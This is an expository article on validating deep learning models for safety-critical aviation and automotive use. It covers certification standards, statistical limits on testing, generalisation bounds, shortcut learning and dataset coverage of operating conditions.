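# Validating deep learning models for safety-critical use: data quality, uncertainty and explanation

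## What safety certification asks for and how a learned function differs

A safety-critical system can kill or injure people if it fails. Examples are an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes, a railway signal and an infusion pump. Before such a system enters service, someone has to show that it is safe enough, and in aviation a public authority has to agree. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) adopts a standard definition of certification, which is a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. The requirements therefore come first, and most of the evidence is used to show that the product meets them.

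Deep neural networks fit this pattern badly. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and engineers want networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as finding a distant aircraft in a camera image. Validating a network for safety-critical use means gathering enough evidence to rely on it in situations that nobody tested. That evidence comes from test results, the data used to develop the network, estimates of its uncertainty and explanations of its outputs.

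### From hazard to tested code

In aviation, the conventional method starts with the aircraft and works down to the software. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. The severity of the result, from no safety effect to catastrophic, determines the function's assurance level, which sets how rigorous its developers must be. The levels run from E, the least demanding, to A. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small network that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's computer. The same network falls under level A for emergency lighting but level D for cabin lighting, because the harm from a mistake differs.

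Severity also limits how often a function may fail. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, states that where losing a function on a large transport aircraft would be catastrophic, no single failure may cause the loss, and the rate of loss may not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rapita Systems, a supplier of test tools, lists 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. No test campaign can observe a billion flight hours, so the standards for software set rules for its development instead. Stricter rules should leave fewer faults, and authorities accept the remaining likelihood of a fault if the developers followed the rules for their level.

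For airborne software, those rules are in DO-178C, which American and European industry bodies wrote jointly and authorities in both regions accept. The standard sets more objectives at higher levels and specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarises the coverage rules.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
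| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As C, plus every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | As D, plus every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

The method depends on two ideas, one of which is traceability. A system requirement leads to high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and each of those leads to particular lines of code and tests. The links run in both directions, so an auditor can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there.

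The other idea is structural coverage. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or unintended behaviour. Suppose a warning program sounds an alarm if another aircraft is closing and is either within one nautical mile or less than 40 seconds away. A single test in which the alarm sounds can run every statement. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can independently affect the outcome, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. This rule has three conditions and needs four tests, chosen so that for each condition, two tests differ only in that condition and give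 different results.

### A detector for nearby aircraft

A hypothetical product for small aircraft uses a forward-facing camera on the nose. A computer finds other aircraft in the images and shows them to the pilot, who remains responsible for avoiding them. The product needs no equipment on the other aircraft, so it can detect traffic that existing collision-avoidance systems miss.

The design follows a real one analysed in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the Swiss company Daedalean. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network takes one tile at a time and returns a box for each aircraft it finds, with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone) and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Conventional software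 then links the boxes from successive images into tracks and discards those that do not persist. The pilot sees only the tracks.

Everything here except the network can follow the usual DO-178C process. For instance, the rule for when a box becomes a track is a few lines of code written to meet a requirement.

### How the network gets its behaviour

A deep neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function before passing the results on. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector for images of this size can have on the order of 100 million of them.

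Training sets them. Developers collect images x₁ to xₙ, and people label each one with the right answer yᵢ, here the boxes and categories. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output f(xᵢ; w), computed with weights w, lies from the label. Training tries to make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The computer runs images forward through the network, calculates the loss, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed to it. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, wⱼ ← wⱼ − η ∂L/∂wⱼ, where η is a small step size, and repeats the cycle, sometimes millions of times.

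Developers split their labelled data into three parts. The training set drives the weight updates. The validation set serves for comparing candidate networks and settings, such as the number of layers. The test set stays out of both activities, and the chosen network meets it only at the end, so that the score reflects images that had no influence on the design. If developers try many networks on the test set and keep the best, the score loses that meaning. (The name "validation set" is unlucky. In aviation, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the product meets them.)

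After that, the developers freeze the weights and convert the network to run on flight hardware, which usually differs from the machines used for training. They have to show that the conversion did not change the network's behaviour. The network does not learn in flight. A frozen network is not random, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it responds consistently to similar inputs. The difficulty is that its logic comes from correlations in the data, and no engineer wrote it.

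Delseny and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a trained model can differ from the intended function. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the function. The training procedure may stop at mediocre weights when better ones exist. And the training set is a sample of the possible inputs, so the best weights for the sample may not be the best in flight. More computing power can help with the first two problems but not the third.

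### Where the chain breaks

In conventional development, engineers would refine a requirement such as "The system shall detect any aircraft in the camera's field of view" until a programmer could code from it. Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" to show why this refinement never finishes. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" then needs a definition, and each new definition uses other words that need defining, without ever describing a person in terms of pixels.

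"Aircraft" is also ambiguous. It presumably includes gliders and hot-air balloons, but it may or may not include a paraglider, a toy drone or an airliner parked on an apron below. Even for an undisputed case, such as a distant light aircraft seen head-on, no one can write down which arrangements of grey pixels count as one. All language is ambiguous in this way, but the problem is worst when the concept is furthest from the raw input, as it is in the tasks engineers use machine learning for.

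In practice, if the people who labelled the images drew boxes around gliders and ignored balloons, the network will tend to report gliders and ignore balloons, regardless of the requirement. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and must meet the same standards as any other specification, including correctness, completeness and consistency. But the dataset also contains patterns nobody meant to specify. If most of the helicopters in the images hover over water, the network may learn to treat water as evidence of a helicopter. Tambon and colleagues note more generally that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

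Traceability is also only partly achievable for a learned function. Luettig and colleagues describe tracing the high-level requirement to requirements on performance and data, and then to the datasets, which replace the low-level requirements. An auditor can check those links. But the next link, from data to behaviour, passes through training, which produces a very long list of numerical weights. No particular weight implements "ignore birds", and nobody can start from a weight and find the requirement that justifies it, although certification also requires tracing in that direction. Structural coverage, the usual safeguard against unintended behaviour, fails too, because a single input can exercise the whole network.

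A typical requirement for a learned component, in an example from Luettig and colleagues, is that it recognise an object with 98% probability. Testing can confirm this figure, but a 2% miss rate is far above a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, let alone 10⁻⁹. If the detector processes one image per second and misses a visible aircraft in 2% of images, it will miss 72 times for every hour that traffic is in view. The tracking software can bridge an isolated miss but not a long run of them, and runs are likely because the cause of a miss, such as low sun, tends to last from one image to the next. Delseny and colleagues argue that where a model's own error rate is well above the acceptable risk, engineering the model more carefully will not solve the problem, and the system needs an independent means of catching the errors.

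A system with uncertain outputs can still be approved. Aviation regulators accept satellite navigation on the basis of a stated accuracy at 95% probability. They also accept Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and, like neural networks, depend on empirical data. But a Kalman filter has only a few inputs and contains an explicit model of the physics, which engineers can use to bound its error. One colour tile from the example camera has 786,432 input values, and there is no physical model of what aircraft look like.

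### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Designers can narrow the problem by limiting the conditions in which a system may be used. The stated range of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD), a term from SAE J3016, a standard on automated driving. Cima and colleagues list conditions for their traffic detector that also suit the hypothetical one: visual flight from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft banked by no more than 60 degrees.

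The ODD defines when the pilot can rely on the detector, but not how well the network performs under those conditions. Luettig and colleagues stress that measured performance holds for the distribution of the data used to measure it, meaning the mix of inputs and how often each occurs, and that this distribution is not the same as the ODD. Suppose the developers gathered all their images over green farmland in summer. A flight over snow at noon in January is inside the ODD, but their data contains nothing like it. Such a difference between the inputs in use and those in training and testing is called a distribution shift. It can also develop after approval, as new types of drone appear or a camera lens ages.

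The lamp-identifying network shows that a model can score perfectly in validation and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Luettig and colleagues trained it on electrical measurements of LEDs in four colours, with 20 LEDs per colour and 20 measurements per LED. It classified every example in the training and validation data correctly. When the team gave it measurements from electric motors and empty sockets, it was wrong every time and mostly reported 100% confidence. On LEDs that the team had aged artificially, it was right in 83.3% of cases.

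The motors were an extreme test for a very small network, which could only choose between LED colours and so had no correct answer to give. Those error rates are not evidence of how a network would perform on camera images. A less dramatic finding from the same study is closer to what the aircraft detector would face. Some measurements taken to check the effect of temperature turned out to include a different type of green LED, whose electrical behaviour resembled that of a blue one. The network confused the two, and a separate check for abnormal inputs accepted the measurements because they looked like those of normal blue LEDs.

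### Evidence about outputs and evidence about the model

A test result shows which boxes a network produced for a given set of images and how many were right. For conventional code, the requirements and the readable source also give a reason to expect the same behaviour on the next input. For a network, that reason has to come from other evidence. This evidence can concern the network's data (whether the images cover winter, and whether the labels are right), its uncertainty (whether its confidence drops on inputs it handles badly) and its internal reasons (whether a box depends on the aircraft or on the water behind it). EASA has built an approval process called learning assurance around evidence of how developers handled the data and the training. The FAA, its American counterpart, puts more weight on the finished model, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the characteristics it wants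 applicants to address include the completeness of the data and a level of confidence alongside the expected error.

Neither confidence values nor explanations directly show how the model works. The network computes a confidence of 0.9 with the same weights that produced the box, and the LED classifier's 100% shows that such a number can be unreliable. An explanation, such as a heat map that marks the pixels behind a detection, comes from another algorithm with its own assumptions. It may highlight the aircraft even though the network relied on the horizon. A confidence value therefore needs checking against how often the network is right, and a heat map needs checking by altering the highlighted pixels and observing how the output changes.

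## Why passing output tests leaves gaps

Suppose the aircraft detector passes its tests by finding 98% of the aircraft in 10,000 labelled images and warning the pilot of all the traffic on a series of test flights. It could still be unsafe, for four reasons. There may be too few tests to support the failure rate that the safety assessment requires. The test conditions may differ from those of later flights. Another network with the same score might behave quite differently over snow, and the developers cannot tell from the score which one they have. Finally, the usual check that tests have reached every part of a program does not work on a network.

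### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Assume that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p at 95% confidence, testers need a clean run so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time if p were really that high:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

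The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support the claim that p is below about 3/n. If the detector misses no aircraft in 300 test encounters, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A single miss in those 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 100.

For failure rates per hour, hours of operation take the place of trials.

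| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A manufacturer with a large budget could use testing to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, but nobody could show 10⁻⁹ this way. In the classic statement of the problem, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested.

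Butler and Finelli also looked at ways to reduce the test time. One is to fix each bug as testing reveals it, record how the failure probability falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing. The method works for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years, but a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second.

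Redundancy is another possible solution. If two networks each independently missed one encounter in 10,000, both would miss the same aircraft only once in 100 million encounters. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates, and that expert opinion is too weak a reason to assume it. They were writing about separately programmed versions of ordinary software, but networks have the same problem. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe a system in which two networks read airport signs and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. The networks have different architectures, programming languages, training images and developers. This design should catch many errors that only one network makes, but both networks rely on the aircraft's camera, so fog on the lens would degrade the input to both.

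The figures for cars are less extreme, but a developer still could not complete the required testing before launch. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate is close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

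All of this applies to conventional software too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general case against ultra-high reliability claims when all aircraft software was hand-written. They criticised DO-178B, the predecessor of today's airborne software standard, because in their reading it required a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could prove it, and substituted an insufficient certification method. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, yet acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

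What differs for a network is how much weight the tests have to carry, since reviewers cannot fall back on readable, traceable code.

### What a test score assumes about the images

Estimating an ordinary error rate takes far fewer trials than proving a tiny one. For n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate ê is likely to lie from the true rate e:

P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

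Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 images, ε is 0.0136, so the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The same guarantee holds for a network of any size, provided the test images had no influence on its design.

The inequality depends on two assumptions, and aviation data fits neither well. The first is that the images are independent. Successive frames from one flight show the same aircraft against the same sky, so 10,000 frames from 20 flights contain much less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs. A cautious analyst would treat each flight as one unit and average the error within it. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with n = 20, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 30. This is a worst case, and a less general method would usually give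 a narrower range, but treating the frames as independent is unjustified.

The other assumption is that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. Suppose the detector is wrong on 1% of images in clear air and 20% in haze, and that 5% of the test images are hazy. The overall error rate is 1.95%. If an operator then bases the aircraft in a valley where half the flying is in haze, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the network has not changed. The calculation behind the 1.4-point margin was correct, but only for the mix of weather in the test images.

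A test's margin of error does not cover conditions missing from the test set. If a tenth of the images in service show such conditions, the overall error rate could be up to about ten percentage points higher than the test suggested, because the network might be wrong on every one of them. Collecting more images from the original conditions will not lower that figure. Only testing in the new conditions or excluding them from use can do so.

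### Bounds calculated from the network itself

To apply Hoeffding's inequality, developers need labelled images that they have set aside. Theorists have long tried to use a network's training results and some measure of its complexity to bound its error on new data. Such a bound would reduce the need for test data and might also explain why networks generalise. It also matters in practice because EASA asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds in its guidance.

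The classical approach uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can reproduce every possible labelling. A family that can fit any labels at all has learned nothing if it fits the right ones. One common form of the result holds with probability 1 − δ:

e ≤ ê_train + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

The last term falls below 1 only when there are nearly three training images for each unit of d. For deep networks, d can be at least as large as the number of weights. A detector with 100 million weights would therefore need close to 300 million labelled images before the formula could guarantee an error rate below 100%. Researchers call a bound this weak vacuous, because it would hold even for a network that was always wrong.

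PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count of what a network could fit with a measure of how much the training data changed it. The analyst fixes a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. Training leads to another distribution, Q, and the guarantee covers a network that draws its weights at random from Q:

e(Q) ≤ ê_train(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

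KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. With 50,000 training images, a divergence of 5,000 adds 22 percentage points to the training error. A divergence of 100,000 adds 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous. The divergence can be small even with millions of weights if Q is broad, meaning that the network still works with noise added to its weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this by searching directly for a Q that minimized the bound, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples.

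Those bounds apply to networks with random weights, but an aircraft would carry a network with fixed weights. Later work obtained bounds for much larger models by compressing them, but the guarantee then covers only the compressed model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the relation between the original model and its altered copy is generally uncontrolled. Their method, which leaves the network unchanged, divides the possible inputs into regions, counts the training examples in each, and uses the counts to limit how far the true error can exceed the training error. They applied it to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and every bound was non-vacuous. For one large model with a validation error of 20%, the bound on the true error was 30%.

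Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, get a closer bound on a network's error without using its weights. They take the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer and classify each image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. They repeat the training, holding out a fifth of the data each time. The bound adds up how often the vote is wrong on held-out images, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answer changes when it is trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the bound for one network came within 8 percentage points of its test error. They also bounded the error of the voting classifier alone, using features from a network that other researchers had trained. On ImageNet, the classifier's error was 20.9% and the bound was 23.1%.

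This is rapid progress for research on generalisation, but it helps a certification applicant much less. Applicants usually have a separate test set, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 independent images gives a tighter bound than most of these methods. A guarantee of at most 23% error is also far above any rate in a safety assessment.

Than and Phan's theorem and that of Göring and colleagues also require data drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Göring and colleagues report bounds on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which image classifiers tend to do worse, but they built and evaluated the voting classifier with labelled images from ImageNet-V2 itself. An applicant who had labelled images from the new conditions could test the model on them directly.

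### Equal scores, different networks

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce different networks. If both score 98%, the test gives no reason to prefer either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score together don't determine which of many different functions the developers will get.

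Researchers trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies of a medical network that grades photographs of the retina also performed similarly on the usual test but diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

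The spread between copies in the ImageNet experiment is small compared with the drop they all suffered, so choosing the best copy would have helped little. The finding matters more for what can be concluded from a test result. An applicant who retrains the detector to fix a minor fault, and gets the same score as before, cannot assume that the new network handles low sun as the old one did, so each retrained network needs to go through the stress tests again.

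Underspecification does harm mainly when it is combined with distribution shift. If the test images matched the conditions of use exactly, networks with the same test score would make errors at the same rate in service, though not necessarily on the same images. Shortcuts are the clearest example. A network that has learned a shortcut can score as well as one that has learned the intended feature while the shortcut and the feature appear together, but the networks perform differently when conditions change and the two no longer do.

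The best-documented examples come from hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

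Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the others, so a model could score well by identifying the hospital, without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. They also found that a network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana set contained few cases of pneumonia. The 0.861 does not depend on that set, and it shows that little of the original score needed to come from signs of disease.

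Researchers trained many networks for detecting COVID-19 on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such a system. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the original sources and about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. They used explanation methods to look for the cause and found that the network relied on text markers and patient positioning. They also warned that a test at a second hospital may fail to expose a shortcut, because that hospital may follow the same practices as the first.

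Later work suggests that other models have similar problems. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on machine learning for COVID-19 imaging and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance, even though knees hold no such information. The researchers took this as a warning that networks easily pick up hidden patterns, such as signs of which clinic took the image.

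The aircraft detector could learn similar shortcuts, such as treating water as evidence of a helicopter. Splitting the data at random would not expose this shortcut, because most helicopters in both the training and test sets would be over water.

### Covering the code and covering the neurons

Structural coverage fails for a network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, one test case can reach 100%. Conventional code is full of decisions, and each input takes one route through them. A network's code is mostly loops that multiply and add, and they run in full for every image. The common activation function max(0, x) has two branches, but the code runs it millions of times for one image and soon takes both. The coverage tool then reports that the tests are complete after one image, whether it showed an aircraft or a blank sky.

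In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore*. They compared the individual units of a network, its neurons, to the statements of a program. A test set T covers a neuron if at least one input in T drives the neuron's output above a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage(T) = (number of neurons with output above t for some input in T) / (number of neurons)

DeepXplore measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. It reports that a few inputs could run all the code while activating no more than 34% of the neurons, so the measure at least separates a small test set from a large one. To generate tests, its tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It then uses the gradient to alter the image step by step, aiming to change one network's answer while the others keep theirs and to activate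 an inactive neuron. No person has to label the new image, because disagreement between the networks shows that at least one is wrong. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including some for steering cars.

The errors were real, but they came from searching for disagreement as well as for inactive neurons. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues separated the two in 2020, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took standard methods for generating misleading images and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. Higher coverage tended to go with fewer errors found, less natural images, and mistakes concentrated in fewer classes. They concluded that developers should not treat neuron coverage as a goal.

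The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage was probably weak from the start. A statement in a program does something definite, and a tester who never runs it learns nothing about it. A neuron's output crossing a threshold has no definite meaning by itself, because the network's behaviour depends on combinations of thousands of outputs. Covering every neuron once leaves nearly all of those combinations untested.

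In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced a newer measure, surprise adequacy, which scores a test input by how far the pattern of network activity it causes lies from the patterns caused by the training data. On this view, a good test set should range from familiar inputs to surprising ones. In 2023 Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead measured how varied the test images were, using features from a separate network rather than the internals of the one being tested. They found that this variety was associated with finding more distinct faults, while the coverage measures they compared it with showed no such association. If that holds up, testers should focus on the dataset, for instance by counting which combinations of operating conditions the images contain. Neither kind of measure yet has the standing that decision coverage has for code, where a missed branch is a definite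 finding that someone must resolve.

### What better testing can recover

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that much of this criticism is about using a single average score on one dataset. Test engineers have other methods, though each helps more with some gaps than with others.

One approach is to report results by situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into cells, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. If a detector found r people in one cell and missed s, its estimated detection rate there is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting estimate of one half, which has less influence as observations accumulate. The uncertainty of the estimate is 2/(r + s + 2). When the situation itself is uncertain, say 80% likely to be fog and 20% likely to be clear, the method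 adds 0.8 of the observation to the fog cell and 0.2 to the clear cell.

The team tried this with an object detector for cars on 10,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset. The average hides how the detector performed on pedestrians.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
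| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The figure for fog is based on 22 pedestrians and has a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 44%, which is still clearly below the pooled average of 65%. An engineer could respond by collecting more images in fog or by excluding fog from the approved conditions, but would not have known to do either from the pooled average alone.

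Tallies of this kind narrow the distribution-shift gap when only the mix of situations changes, as in the hazy valley, because an operator can multiply each cell's rate by its new frequency to get a corrected total. The method does not cover situations that nobody listed, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes a constant failure rate within each cell, but failures may cluster inside one, for example among pedestrians in dark clothing at night. It makes the sample-size problem worse, because every cell needs its own evidence. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 cells. At 300 failure-free encounters per cell, enough to support a miss rate of 1%, the test programme would need almost 18 million encounters.

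Simulation can supply numbers like that. It also lets testers place the same aircraft over water, snow and forest while changing nothing else, which directly tests whether a network relies on a shortcut and is a good way to distinguish two networks with equal scores. Revisiting their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. For a camera-based network, testers also have to consider whether the simulated images are realistic enough. One of the networks that Dmitriev and colleagues trained reached an average precision of 100% on a test set of images generated by a flight simulator. This score is good evidence about simulated signs, but how much it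 reveals about a real sign in rain depends on how faithfully the simulator renders rain, which can only be checked against real images.

Data from service comes from the right distribution by definition. Developers can gather it before approval by running a network in shadow mode, in which it processes live images but its outputs affect nothing. To identify the aircraft a detector missed, they would need an independent reference, such as radio position reports from other traffic. After launch, evidence accumulates faster. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Test driving could not have provided such strong evidence before launch, but the public had to share the road with the cars while Waymo collected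 it.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini notes that the RAND calculation assumes an unchanged system used in an unchanged way. Strictly speaking, retraining the network therefore creates a new system with no hours in service. The findings of D'Amour and colleagues make this strict reading hard to dismiss for neural networks.

Bayesian methods can carry over evidence from earlier versions, development practice or similar products. They express this evidence as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it with each new result. Suppose engineers give an 80% probability that a new system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, 10% that it is 10⁻⁷ and 10% that it is 10⁻⁵. The system then runs for 300,000 hours without failing. The chance of that is only 5% at a rate of 10⁻⁵, so the probability of that rate drops from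 10% to about 0.6%. The chance is 97% at 10⁻⁷, nearly the same as at 10⁻⁹, so the probability of 10⁻⁷ barely changes, rising from 10% to 10.8%.

The 300,000 hours of testing have therefore ruled out only a higher failure rate, and confidence in 10⁻⁹ still comes almost entirely from what the engineers assumed at the beginning. Bishop similarly observes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice not one low enough for avionics. Littlewood and Strigini think the probabilistic approach is useful partly because it exposes such limited grounds for confidence. They also reject any fixed numerical limit on what an assessor may claim, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available. For a conventional program, that evidence might include a formal proof or a long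 record of similar code. The developers of a first-generation aircraft detector have to find it in the dataset and the network's behaviour.

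## Checking that a dataset covers the conditions of use

Before training, developers can compare a dataset with the operational design domain (ODD) to find gaps, such as a lack of images over snow. A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant condition and combination of conditions in the ODD, and representative if it contains them in the same proportions as in use.

### From a list of conditions to a list of gaps

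Developers first describe the operational design domain (ODD) with parameters they can measure. For instance, they have to replace "daytime" with a range of sun angles. A simplified description for the detector might have eight parameters with four values each.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Ground | Farmland, water, snow, city |
| Sky | Clear, haze, broken cloud, overcast |
| Sun | Behind the camera, to the side, high ahead, low ahead |
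| Other aircraft's type | Light aeroplane, airliner, helicopter, drone |
| Its distance | Under 1 km, 1–2 km, 2–4 km, over 4 km |
| Its aspect | Head-on, tail-on, side-on, banked |
| Its place in the image | Well above the horizon, just above, just below, well below |
| Bank angle of the camera aircraft | Under 5°, 5–20°, 20–40°, 40–60° |

Next, developers decide what share of the data each value should have. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the shares from real operations if possible, and otherwise from simulations, a physical argument or expert opinion, in that order of preference. If none of these is available, developers should flag the parameter as undefined. Even real data can be unrepresentative. Radio position reports would show how often aircraft meet at each distance,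 but they leave out aircraft without transmitters, for which the detector is most needed.

Developers then tag every image with its eight values. They can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's heading, and take visibility from weather reports, but someone may have to judge the other aircraft's aspect by eye. The developers then count the images for each value and each combination of values, list the gaps, collect more images and count again.

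The same team at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, counted the combinations of input ranges for VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance network that advises pilots to climb or descend (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). The network has five inputs, including the difference in altitude between the two aircraft and the time τ until they are closest. Dividing the inputs into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. Using only one bin each for the other aircraft's climb rate and the previous advice reduced this to 192,000.

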